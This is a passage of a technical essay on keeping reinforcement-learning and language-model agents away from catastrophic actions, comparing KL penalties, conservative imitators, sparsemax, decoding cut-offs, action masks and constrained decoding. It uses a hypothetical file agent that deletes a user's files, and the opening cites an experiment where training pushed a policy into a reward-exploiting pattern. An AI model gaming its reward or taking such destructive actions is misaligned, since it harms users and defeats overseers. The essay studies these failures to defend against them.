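The experiment supports the claim that training can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general, because silence is a simple pattern for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The outcome was also bad but not catastrophic. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still described current systems as too weak to show the theoretical failure precisely.

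Commenters have offered less formal accounts of the same effect. One commenter in the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mainly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to constrain long-term plans, so a model can write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to exploiting the reward. Another, in a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, compares the silent teacher to adversarial images, which differ only slightly from ordinary ones but make a classifier fail.

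### An imitator that can give an action zero probability

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a reference policy that underestimates every probability. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes such an imitator. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by their weight given the data so far, and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.

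Suppose two models of the assistant remain. One edits with probability 0.7, asks with probability 0.3 and never deletes. The other gives these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.9, and with the remaining probability of 0.1 the imitator leaves the decision to the human demonstrator. The imitator never deletes anything itself, because one of the two models gives deletion zero probability.

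If α is less than δ times the initial weight on the true demonstrator's policy, that policy stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so any upper bound on the first also bounds the second. If the demonstrator never takes an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and so does any policy with a finite divergence from the imitator.

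This solves the problem of the imperfect reference in principle, and the need for help declines over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the probability of asking for help is cubed at each step, the sum over all steps is finite, so the probability must approach zero. But requests may never stop completely. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem and still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

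In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves after enough unsuitable suggestions. The imitator considered about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average. About three eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked for help with roughly 4 percent of recommendations. No client left in any of 20 runs.

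The method has serious limits, most of which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently for realistic models, so they could not test it as a reference for a language model. To choose α, the designer also has to guess how much starting weight the true demonstrator's policy has. If the remaining models disagree enough, the imitator gives every action zero probability, and the agent can do nothing without help. An agent that stays close to human behaviour may also be unable to do much better than people.

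Commenters in the forum discussion disagree about how serious that last limit is. One argues that the plan fails as soon as people want an AI system to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replies that generalizing from past "normal behaviour" to a new situation may be no harder than generalizing from past rewards. The first answers that rewards generalize farther, because a person can recognize a won game of chess or a cure for malaria without understanding every step that led to it.

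A practical version may also lose the zero probabilities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible demonstrators, although they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophes are possible. If these models are ordinary language models with softmax outputs, each gives every action a positive probability, so the lowest probability across the group is also positive. Training could then raise that probability, as it did for the silent teacher. The designer has to put a zero into the reference deliberately for the policy to inherit it. Removing an action with probability p gives a new reference whose KL divergence from the original is only −ln(1−p) nats, or about 0.001 nats when p is 0.001.

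## Truncation by value or probability

If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, a KL-regularized policy does too, however high the action's estimated value rises. Some other regularizers set an action's probability to zero only while its estimated value is low, and make it positive again if the estimate rises. Developers can also set the probabilities of improbable actions to zero after training, as they routinely do with language models.

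### Which regularizers allow zeros

Suppose that in each state the policy maximizes

Σ_a [π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α f(π(a|s))]

where α > 0 is a weight and f is a concave function that rewards spreading probability. With f(x) = −x ln x, this is the entropy bonus. If the agent gives action a slightly more probability, the objective changes at the rate

Q(s,a) + α f′(π(a|s))

where f′ is the slope of f. At the optimum, all actions with positive probability have the same rate c, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving probability from one to another. An action can stay at zero only if its rate there is no higher than c, so

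Q(s,a) ≤ c − α f′(0)

Li and colleagues derive the earlier slope criterion from this condition. The slope of the entropy bonus, −ln x − 1, becomes infinite as the probability x approaches zero, so no finite action value is low enough to make the probability exactly zero. If the bonus has a finite slope at zero, an action with a low enough value gets a probability of exactly zero, provided the weight α is small enough. A very large α makes the bonus dominate and spreads the probability evenly over all actions.

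A mixed regularizer has an infinite slope at zero if any of its parts does, because the slopes add. Adding any amount of Shannon entropy (the entropy used so far) to a sparse regularizer therefore restores full support, as does adding a KL penalty toward a full-support reference policy. Capping the entropy bonus avoids this. Li and colleagues also test a bonus equal to the smaller of −ln x and 2(1−x) per unit of probability. Below a probability of about 0.2, 2(1−x) is smaller, so the slope at zero is finite.

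The same criterion appears in the theory of classifiers. Some loss functions have a separation margin, meaning that the loss drops to zero once the correct class's score exceeds the others by a fixed amount. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) links margins to sparse predictions. For two classes, the test for a margin in *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) is whether the regularizer's derivative stays finite at probabilities of 0 and 1. A classifier with a softmax output has no margin, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

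### Sparsemax

Lee and colleagues use f(x) = x(1−x)/2, which comes from a family of entropies that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988. Its slope is 1/2 − x, so the slope at zero is 1/2. The objective becomes

Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a) + (α/2) (1 − Σ_a π(a|s)²)

Completing the square turns this into

−(α/2) Σ_a (π(a|s) − Q(s,a)/α)²

plus terms that don't depend on the policy. The best policy is therefore the probability distribution closest to the list of numbers Q(s,a)/α in ordinary Euclidean distance. The set of all distributions over the actions is called the probability simplex, and with three actions it is a triangle. The closest point often lies on an edge or corner of the triangle, where at least one probability is zero. This projection onto the simplex is called sparsemax.

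To compute it, write z(a) for Q(s,a)/α and sort these numbers from largest to smallest. The i-th action stays in the support if 1 + i·z_i is greater than z_1 + … + z_i. If K actions stay, their probabilities are

π(a|s) = z(a) − θ, with θ = (sum of the K largest z − 1) / K

and all other actions get zero.

For the file agent at α = 2, the values 10, 9 and 0 become 5, 4.5 and 0. Editing stays because it has the highest value. Asking stays because 1 + 2 × 4.5 = 10 is greater than 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. Deletion is excluded because 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 is less than 5 + 4.5 + 0 = 9.5. The threshold θ is (9.5 − 1)/2 = 4.25, so the agent edits with probability 0.75, asks with probability 0.25 and never deletes. Softmax at τ = 1 gives nearly the same probabilities for editing and asking, 0.731 and 0.269, but gives deletion a probability of 0.000033.

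Deletion has a nonzero probability only if α exceeds 19, and at α = 40 that probability is 17.5 percent. Adding Shannon entropy to the α = 2 objective with any positive weight makes the probability nonzero again. It is below one in 10^37 per step with a weight of 0.1 and about one in 10,000 with a weight of 1.

When the file agent kept earning the entropy bonus after deletion, softmax at τ = 1 deleted with probability 2.9 percent. Under the same assumption, the Tsallis bonus at α = 2 still gives deletion zero probability. It raises the long-run value of deletion to 6, but it also raises the value of editing to about 11.1 and of asking to about 10.1.

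Tsallis entropies with an index q between 1 and 2 give policies between softmax (q = 1, Shannon entropy) and sparsemax (q = 2). With the scaling that Lee and colleagues use, an action always gets zero probability if its value is at least α·q/(2(q−1)) below the best action's value. This gap is α at q = 2, 5.5α at q = 1.1 and 50.5α at q = 1.01, and it becomes infinite as q approaches 1. Da Costa and Modenesi (2026) argue in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system should learn q rather than keep it fixed. But if a designer relies on the zero probabilities, the system must not be free to move q to 1.

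### What value errors do to sparsemax

No probability can exceed 1, so the threshold θ is never more than 1 below the largest z. Any action whose value is at least α below the best therefore gets zero. Value errors of up to ε can shrink the estimated gap by 2ε, so the action keeps its zero under all such errors if

Δ ≥ α + 2ε

For deletion at α = 2, this allows errors of up to 4. In the worst such case, the agent's estimates for editing, asking and deletion are 6, 5 and 4. Sparsemax still gives deletion zero probability, while softmax at τ = 1 gives it 9 percent. If the condition holds for every catastrophic action in every state, the agent never takes one.

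Sparsemax also satisfies an additive continuity guarantee. With two supported actions, it matches the earlier two-action rule with width w = α, so a value error of ε changes each probability by at most ε/α, or 0.5ε at α = 2. The limit for softmax is ε/(2τ), which is also 0.5ε at τ = 1. In the file example, sparsemax therefore removes the risk of deletion without making the choice between editing and asking more sensitive to value errors, in the worst case, than it is under softmax.

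This changes when many actions are in the support. If K actions have positive probability, an error d(a) in each value changes each probability by (d(a) − d̄)/α, where d̄ is the average error over those K actions. The worst case overestimates half of them by ε and underestimates the other half by ε. Each overestimated action then gains ε/α, so

total variation change ≤ K·ε / (2α)

For the earlier agent with a thousand equally good actions, errors of 0.002 at α = 2 are enough to remove all probability from the underestimated half, a change of 0.5 in total variation. The same errors would change softmax at τ = 1 by about 0.001.

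Raising α restores the smoothness, but the policy then chooses worse actions. With a thousand supported actions, α has to be 1,000 to match the smoothness of softmax at τ = 1. If one action is best and the other 999 are each 500 worse, sparsemax with this α loses almost 250 in expected value on a single decision. Softmax at τ = 1 never loses more than ln 1000, or about 6.9. This agrees with what Epasto and colleagues proved: up to a constant factor, no rule can be smoother than softmax in total variation for the same loss in value.

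Neither the gap condition nor the additive guarantee helps if the agent badly overestimates the value of deletion. Suppose it values editing and asking correctly but values deletion at 9.5. Sparsemax at α = 2 edits with probability 0.583, deletes with probability 0.333 and asks with probability 0.083. Softmax at τ = 1 deletes slightly less often, with probability 0.307. Under sparsemax, the probability of deletion is zero up to an estimated value of 8.5 and then rises by a third of the excess. At an estimate of 8.6, the agent deletes once in 30 steps on average.

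### Performance and exploration

Lee and colleagues bound how much reward an agent can lose to regularization. With n actions, the expected discounted reward falls short of the best possible by at most

sparsemax: α(n−1) / (2n(1−γ))

softmax: τ ln(n) / (1−γ)

At γ = 0.9, the bounds for the file agent are 6.7 for sparsemax with α = 2 and 11.0 for softmax with τ = 1. With a thousand actions, they are about 10 and 69. Li and colleagues extend the comparison to other regularizers and find that the loss depends on the size of the bonus per unit of probability when an action has probability 1/n. The comparison holds the weights α and τ fixed, so it doesn't account for the smoothness sparsemax loses when many actions are in the support.

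In the first experiments, Lee and colleagues tested 27 combinations of exploration method, learning rule and regularization weight on two simulated control tasks with finely discretized actions. In the pendulum-balancing task, four of the five best combinations used sparsemax to explore. In the task of reaching a target with a robot arm, sparsemax slightly outperformed ε-greedy exploration, and no softmax method was among the five best. Each result is an average of only three runs.

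Li and colleagues compared regularizers on four Atari games, and Shannon entropy did worse than three sparse alternatives in all but one game. The Tsallis regularizer also did consistently better than Shannon entropy in four robot simulations when both had the same weight, although equal weights don't make the two bonuses equally strong. Nachum, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs*, also found an advantage for Tsallis entropy when there were many actions. All of these comparisons measure lost reward.

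Later work is less favourable to sparsemax. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning*, report that value-based methods typically do worse with sparsemax than with Shannon entropy, because the agent often explores too little with sparsemax. If early errors make a good action look bad, sparsemax may give it zero probability, and the agent then collects no data that could correct the estimate, whereas with softmax it would still try the action occasionally. The earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues may have given different results because of their tasks, which had many near-identical actions, so an agent lost little by ignoring some of them.

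Zeros also break learning methods that use the logarithm of the policy. One successful method, Munchausen reinforcement learning, adds this logarithm to the reward. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, found that the method learned almost nothing with sparsemax, even on the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and adding a small constant inside it doesn't recover the information the method needs about differences in value. The researchers replaced the logarithm with a generalized one that stays finite at zero, and the method then worked.

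They want sparse policies because in some safety problems certain actions "must have strictly zero probabilities". Sparsemax gives those actions zero probability only while the agent rates them as bad. A designer can't tell from the formula alone which actions it will exclude.

*Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) uses sparsemax to choose words. It trains an agent to write prompts for a language model one token at a time, and the Tsallis regularizer limits the agent to a small part of the vocabulary. Lowering α leaves fewer tokens with positive probability.

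### Cut-offs applied after training

Most language models have a softmax output, and developers truncate it when they generate text. The usual rules keep some tokens, set the probability of the rest to zero and renormalize. The table shows how many tokens each rule keeps in two states. The four tokens have probabilities of 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 in the first state, and 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20 in the second.

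| Rule | Tokens it keeps | Clear favourite | No clear favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | The k most probable | 2 | 2 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | The smallest set of the most probable tokens whose total reaches p | 1 | 4 |
| Min-p, ratio 0.1 | Those with at least this fraction of the top token's probability | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed threshold, 0.015 | Those above the threshold | 3 | 4 |
| Temperature zero | Only the most probable | 1 | 1 |

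Hewitt and colleagues proposed the fixed threshold in 2022 as ε-sampling, along with a variant whose threshold adapts to the entropy of the distribution. Min-p is more recent. All these rules are meant to improve the text. According to *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), the improbable tokens these rules remove tend to occur where the model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge. The gain in accuracy can be modest. In *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) found that top-k raised a mathematics model's score on a set of problems from 53.0 to 56.2 percent at a temperature of 0.9.

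They also show that these rules solve the same kind of optimization problem as softmax and sparsemax. Temperature zero gives the regularizer no weight, while top-k and top-p maximize score plus entropy over a restricted set of tokens. Top-k and top-p therefore give some tokens zero probability because of the restriction, not the regularizer. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that lets users combine several regularizers, and most of its rules also produce zeros only through the restriction. When no exact formula is available, the library repeatedly multiplies each probability by a positive exponential. A finite number of these steps never turns a positive probability into an exact zero, so any zeros must come from the restriction.

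How bad an action has to be before a rule removes it depends on the rule. For a softmax policy, min-p with ratio p_min removes every action with

Δ > τ ln(1/p_min)

At τ = 1 and a ratio of 0.1, this gap is 2.3. As with sparsemax, errors of up to ε raise the required gap by 2ε. Top-p is guaranteed to remove an action only if its gap is at least τ ln(n/(1−p)), which is 13.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at τ = 1 and p = 0.95. For top-k, no gap guarantees removal. If k is 3, the file agent keeps deletion however low its value is, because there are only three actions. Unlike sparsemax, all three rules can also make the probabilities jump when a small value error moves an action across the cut-off.

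The order of truncation and temperature also matters. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) notes that the llama.cpp library by default truncates first and then applies the temperature, whereas the Transformers library does the reverse. Suppose the file agent's action values serve as the model's scores, with a temperature of 4 and a min-p ratio of 0.05. Truncating first removes deletion, because its gap of 10 exceeds the cutoff of ln 20, or 3.0. Applying the temperature first raises the cutoff to 4 × 3.0 = 12, so deletion survives with a probability of 4.4 percent.

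*Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cut-off that doesn't depend on the temperature and removes every token below a sharp relative drop in the sorted scores. The paper describes top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature. For top-k, this can be true only of text quality, because changing the temperature doesn't change which k tokens are most probable.

Truncation can also prevent a model from leaving a bad situation. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* studies models that keep repeating the same text. If sampling only adjusts the temperature, the model always has some chance of leaving the loop. If the chance of continuing never exceeds 0.99 per step, the loop lasts at most 99 further steps on average. But top-p with p = 0.9 makes any token with a probability of at least 0.9 certain. If this happens at every position in the loop, the model can never leave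 it. An agent that repeats a harmful action could get stuck in the same way, because the cut-off removes improbable corrections as well as improbable mistakes.

### Harmful text made of ordinary tokens

A cut-off on tokens doesn't limit the probability of a harmful response, because each token in the response can be probable enough to pass the cut-off. Suppose a language model controls the file agent by writing commands. The first token is "edit" with probability 0.8, "ask" with 0.1 and "delete" with 0.1, since the agent sometimes has to remove temporary files. After "delete", the next token is "temporary" with probability 0.85, "everything" with 0.1 and something else with 0.05. The model therefore writes "delete everything" with probability 0.01.

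Min-p with a ratio of 0.1 doesn't prevent the model from writing "delete everything". It keeps "delete", which has more than a tenth of the probability of "edit", and "everything", which has more than a tenth of the probability of "temporary". It removes only the other continuations of "delete", so after renormalization the model writes "delete everything" with probability 0.0105, slightly more often than before.

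If the developer applied the same rule to whole commands, it would remove "delete everything", whose probability of 0.01 is less than a tenth of the 0.8 for editing. "Delete temporary" has a probability of 0.085 and would stay. But a model that writes long responses has far too many possible responses to list and compare this way.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Truncation rules out a response only if at least one of its tokens falls below the cut-off at its position. Renormalization makes the surviving responses at least as likely as before. Top-p keeps a total probability of at least p at each position, so it multiplies the probability of a surviving response of T tokens by at most 1/p^T. At p = 0.95, this bound is 169 for 100 tokens and about 10^22 for 1,000, so it is useless for long responses.

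The earlier text also affects which tokens count as ordinary. A user's request or a document the agent has read can make a harmful continuation probable enough that the cut-off keeps it. This can happen without an attacker. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the silent teacher's own empty turns made further empty turns probable.

Temperature zero removes the randomness but can make a harmful command certain. Suppose a model's first token is "delete" with probability 0.4, "edit" with 0.35 and "ask" with 0.25. After "delete", the model writes "everything" with probability 0.3 or names one of four temporary folders with probability 0.175 each. Ordinary sampling produces "delete everything" 12 percent of the time, about a third as often as it produces "edit". At temperature zero the model always writes "delete everything", because each of those tokens is the most probable at its position.

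## Action masking: removing listed actions before sampling

An action mask lists, for each state, the actions to remove before sampling. If the developer already knows that a command is never acceptable, masking it is simpler than relying on a cut-off on token probabilities, because the mask removes the command whatever the agent's estimates are. A cut-off can leave "delete everything" in place because it depends on the probability the model assigns to each token.

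### The algorithm and its gradient

A softmax policy computes a score for each action, such as Q(s,a)/τ, and turns the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces every forbidden action's score with minus infinity before this last step. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so

π_mask(a|s) = π(a|s) / (1 − p) if a is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where p is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to forbidden actions. If the file agent masks deletion at τ = 10, the probability of editing rises from 0.44 to 0.525 and the probability of asking from 0.40 to 0.475. If the mask forbids every action, the formula breaks down, and the designer has to supply a fallback action.

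As long as the list doesn't depend on the value estimates, the masked policy is an ordinary softmax over fewer actions, so the total variation bound and the log-ratio bound both still hold. The forbidden actions stay at zero. (If the agent has to estimate the list, small errors can make the probabilities jump.)

Masking an action changes the gradient used in training. Policy-gradient methods adjust the scores after each action, in proportion to the reward that followed. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores, so each has a probability of 0.25. If the agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, the gradient is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for that action's score and −0.25 for each of the others. If a mask forbids the third action, the other three each have a probability of one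 third, and the gradient becomes 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The forbidden action's gradient is zero because the mask replaces its score with a constant.

They prove that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the standard policy gradient theorem applies to the masked policy.

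The proof doesn't cover a common shortcut, which samples from the masked policy but computes the gradient from the unmasked one. Huang and Ontañón tested this in a simplified real-time strategy game where an agent directs workers to harvest resources. The shortcut caused far larger KL divergences between successive policies than any other method they tried. On the largest map, agents using it took 49 percent of the training time to reach the target score of 40, compared with 18 percent for agents using the correct gradient.

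Because the gradient is zero, training also doesn't teach the agent to avoid the forbidden action. Suppose the file agent has a separate score for each action, all starting at zero, and trains with deletion masked. Training raises the score for editing to 0.5 and lowers the score for asking to −0.5, so the agent edits with probability 0.731 and asks with probability 0.269. The score for deletion stays at zero. If someone then removes the mask, the agent deletes everything with probability 0.31.

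When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from trained agents, the agents' average score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the two largest. On those two maps, they picked an invalid unit at least 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps.

For continuous actions, a mask restricts the policy to an allowed range. Suppose a motor's force lies between −1 and 1 and anything above 0.5 is unsafe. Clipping larger values to 0.5 would put a quarter of a uniform policy's probability on exactly 0.5. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) instead rescales the whole range to fit the allowed interval. This avoids the concentration at 0.5 but also changes safe actions, so a force of 0 becomes −0.25. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends masking from intervals to more complex sets. The closest parallel to a discrete mask is to set the probability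 outside the allowed set to zero and renormalize. *Improving Stochastic Action Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2026) notes that the log-probabilities and entropy needed for training then become intractable under complex constraints.

### Penalties compared with masks

A designer could instead subtract a penalty P from the reward for a forbidden action. This lowers the action's value by P and multiplies its softmax weight by exp(−P/τ). For an unlikely action, the probability shrinks by about the same factor. With P = 10 and τ = 1, the file agent's probability of deletion falls from 0.000033 to about 1.5 in a billion, which is still above zero.

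The effect of a penalty also depends on how the agent otherwise rates the action. If a programming error leads the agent to rate deletion at 11, the same penalty lowers the rating to 1, and the agent deletes with probability 0.00009 per step. A mask keeps the probability at zero with or without the error.

An agent that learns from experience also has to take a forbidden action before it can learn about the penalty. In the strategy game, forbidden actions had no effect, but they were so numerous that the agents struggled to learn anything else. The chance of picking a valid unit at random was 1 in 8 on the smallest map and 1 in 288 on the largest. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 eventually worked as well as a mask, while a penalty of 1 discouraged the agents so much that they scored nothing. On the three larger maps, none of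 the penalties produced an average score above 1, whereas agents with masks reached 40 every time.

### How training without a mask suppresses useful actions

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) found another problem with training without a mask. An agent that learns to avoid an action where it is invalid can also become less likely to take it where it is valid. They call an action valid if it is both possible and safe in the current state. Suppose the file agent may delete temporary folders but not the user's files, and it spends its early training among the user's files. By the time it first sees a temporary folder, it may have almost stopped deleting anything.

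This happens because a neural network uses the same parameters in every state. In their analysis, the score of action a in state s is the dot product φ(s)·w_a, where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state and w_a is a list of weights for the action. Suppose a has been invalid in every state visited so far but is valid in s*, a state the agent has not yet visited.

In the visited states, a is worse than some valid action, so each training step moves w_a in a direction that lowers its score there. If φ(s*) resembles the descriptions of the visited states, the score at s* falls too. Let K_T be the total fall after T steps. The changes in the scores of all n actions add up to zero, so some other scores must rise. If all scores start at zero, the denominator of the softmax formula therefore never drops below its starting value of n, because the exponential function is convex. The numerator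 for a is exp(−K_T), so

π_T(a|s*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

This bound is exponential in K_T but not necessarily in the number of training steps, because the downward push at each step shrinks in proportion to the action's probability in the visited states. If s* looked exactly like those states, the action's probability would fall roughly as 1/T. The action may still become far too rare for the agent to discover its use.

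An entropy bonus offers limited protection. An early version of the paper derived a lower bound of exp(−r_max/(τ(1−γ))) on the action's probability, where r_max is the largest reward and τ is the weight of the bonus. Two networks in the experiments used τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Even if the largest reward is only 1, the bound is exp(−10,000), which is practically zero. The derivation also applied the bonus at s*, although training doesn't directly adjust the policy in states the agent hasn't visited. In the published version, Zabounidis and colleagues describe the bonus as "reactive rather than preventive" because it opposes the suppression only after the agent has visited the state and the action has become rare there. A larger bonus would also leave more probability on actions that really are invalid.

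They tested the prediction in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The agent must descend staircases to progress, but it can do so only while standing on one and after killing eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending when it was valid fell from 1/43, or 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. In a corridor task from MiniHack, another set of game environments, the probability of opening a door next to the agent fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Agents trained with a mask took these actions with probability roughly 0.5 to 1 when they were valid.

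The suppression mostly delayed learning. In the corridor task, the largest network needed 84 percent of its training frames to reach the top score without a mask and 63 percent with one, although both figures varied by more than ten points between runs. After a billion frames of Craftax, agents trained without masks scored only 4 to 12 percent lower than agents trained with them.

### Replacing the true mask with a learned one

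The games supply an exact list of valid actions, but a robot or an office assistant may have no such list once deployed. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained a classifier alongside the policy. It shares most of the policy's network and predicts which actions are valid in the current state. The agent uses the true mask during training, and afterwards it masks every action whose predicted probability of being valid is 50 percent or less.

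The table gives average Craftax scores over four runs for three types of network.

| Network | No mask | True mask, no classifier | Classifier, tested with true mask | Classifier, tested with predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid with a transformer layer | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The paper reports that the predicted mask reduced performance by 2 percent, comparing the agent's score of 43.2 with the 43.9 scored by an agent that never had a mask. With the true mask, the first agent scored 48.8, so switching to the predicted mask lowered its score by 11 percent. The predicted mask barely reduced the feedforward network's performance.

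Agents trained with a mask but no classifier fell to −0.9 when tested with predicted masks. An appendix attributes this to the missing classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how the policy would behave without any mask.

The classifier's predictions were 99 percent accurate, but its training weighted each error by how much the error would change the policy. This is a sensible way to preserve performance. However, if the policy already gives a catastrophic action a very low probability, wrongly classifying that action as valid hardly changes the policy, so training does little to correct the error. For safety, a developer would want to give such errors more weight.

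### What a mask costs under a KL penalty

Masking fits easily with a KL penalty. Let p now be the total probability that the reference policy gives to forbidden actions, and let π_ref,mask be the reference after masking. On every allowed action, π_ref equals (1−p) times π_ref,mask. For any policy π that never takes a forbidden action, it follows that

KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π_ref,mask) − ln(1−p)

The first term on the right is never negative, so any policy that obeys the mask has a KL divergence from the reference of at least −ln(1−p) nats, and the masked reference achieves this minimum. Removing an action with a reference probability of one in a million adds a minimum divergence of about a millionth of a nat. If the forbidden actions have a total probability of 0.001 at each of a thousand steps, masking them all adds at least about 1 nat. Removing half of the reference's probability in a single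 decision adds at least 0.69 nats.

Masking may lower the agent's own objective by more than this if the unmasked policy gives forbidden actions a high probability. The identity from Dymetman's proof shows that the best masked policy is the unmasked optimum π* with the forbidden actions removed and the remaining probabilities renormalized. It scores lower than π* by −β ln(1−p*), where p* is the probability of forbidden actions under π*. When the file agent wrongly rated deletion at 11, its KL-regularized policy at β = 0.1 deleted with probability 0.97. Masking deletion then lowers the objective by about 0.36, but that loss comes from the agent's mistaken estimate.

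The reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), becomes infinite if the mask removes any action that the reference might take, however rarely. A training method that uses this divergence therefore needs the same mask on the reference, or a mask that leaves invalid actions a small positive probability. When Zabounidis and colleagues calculated the weights for their classifier, they kept the divergence finite by setting the scores of invalid actions to −20 instead of minus infinity. This is harmless in a weight calculation, but using −20 to mask the agent's actual choices would make forbidden actions possible again.

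### When the mask misses something

Now suppose the mask misses a fraction f of the catastrophic choices, measured by the probability that the policy gives them. The residual probability falls from p to about pf. (Renormalizing makes it slightly larger, at pf/(1 − p(1−f)).)

Without a mask, the file agent at τ = 1 has a 28 percent chance of deleting the files within 10,000 steps. If the mask misses the delete command in one percent of states, this chance falls to 0.33 percent, but over a million steps it is 28 percent again. The incomplete mask makes the average time until deletion a hundred times longer, but the agent still deletes the files eventually.

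Multiplying a probability by f has the same effect as a penalty of τ ln(1/f), so a mask that catches 99 percent of catastrophic choices is worth a penalty of 4.6 at τ = 1. It also loosens the earlier temperature limit to

τ ≤ Δ / ln(kTf/δ)

For a risk target of one in a million over a million steps, the temperature limit rises from 0.36 to 0.43, and the sensitivity limit 1/(2τ) falls from 1.38 to 1.15. With a complete mask, the risk target places no limit on the temperature.

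This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't favour choices the mask misses. If the agent wrongly rates deletion at 11, it deletes with probability 0.67 wherever the mask fails. If the mask fails in one percent of states, the agent is almost certain to delete everything within a thousand steps. A miss rate measured on one policy's choices may therefore be far too low for a policy that has since trained against the same mask.

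### Constrained decoding and permitted tools

Constrained decoding applies masks to language models. The developer writes a formal grammar that defines the allowed outputs, such as valid program code or a fixed set of commands. At each step, a parser checks which tokens could still lead to an allowed output, and the software masks all the others. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), all such methods should in theory produce the same masks and differ only in speed.

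A list of permitted tools can work the same way. If the grammar accepts only the names of those tools, the model can't write a call to any other. Naming the permitted tools in the prompt makes other calls unlikely but still possible. Even a strict list doesn't make the permitted tools harmless, since an agent that can only edit files can still delete their contents.

These masks forbid the right outputs, but they can distort the probabilities of the rest. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. If the model gives all 32 five-digit strings the same probability, each of the 17 accepted strings should have probability 1/17 after the others are removed. But the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit, so the model starts with 0 half the time. After that the mask allows only zeros, so the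 model writes 00000 with probability 1/2.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, observed this effect in a real model with the same grammar. They asked the model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90 percent of the time without a mask. With the mask, it produced one only 30 percent of the time, because it often started with 0 and could then only produce 00000.

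The remedy is to condition on the whole output being allowed. Let c(x) be the probability that the model, continuing from the text x without a mask, ends up with an allowed output. The correct probability of the next token is then proportional to

P(next token | text so far) · c(text so far + next token)

The step-by-step mask in effect replaces c with 1 whenever any allowed ending exists, however unlikely. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) formally defines both distributions.

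For an agent, this distortion can cancel the benefit of an incomplete mask. Suppose the model starts with "delete" with probability 0.1, as in the earlier example, and then writes "everything" with probability 0.99 or "backups" with probability 0.01. Both commands would be catastrophic, but the developer forbids only "delete everything". The mask misses one percent of the catastrophic probability, so by the earlier formula the residual should be about 0.001. But a step-by-step mask acts only after the model has written "delete", when "backups" is the only next word still allowed. The model therefore writes "delete backups" with probability 0.1, and the total risk is unchanged. Conditioning on the whole command would give "delete backups" a probability of 0.0011.

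The step-by-step mask also has a larger KL divergence from the unmasked model than conditioning does, at 0.46 nats compared with −ln 0.901, or 0.10 nats. The value for conditioning is the minimum for any policy that never writes "delete everything".

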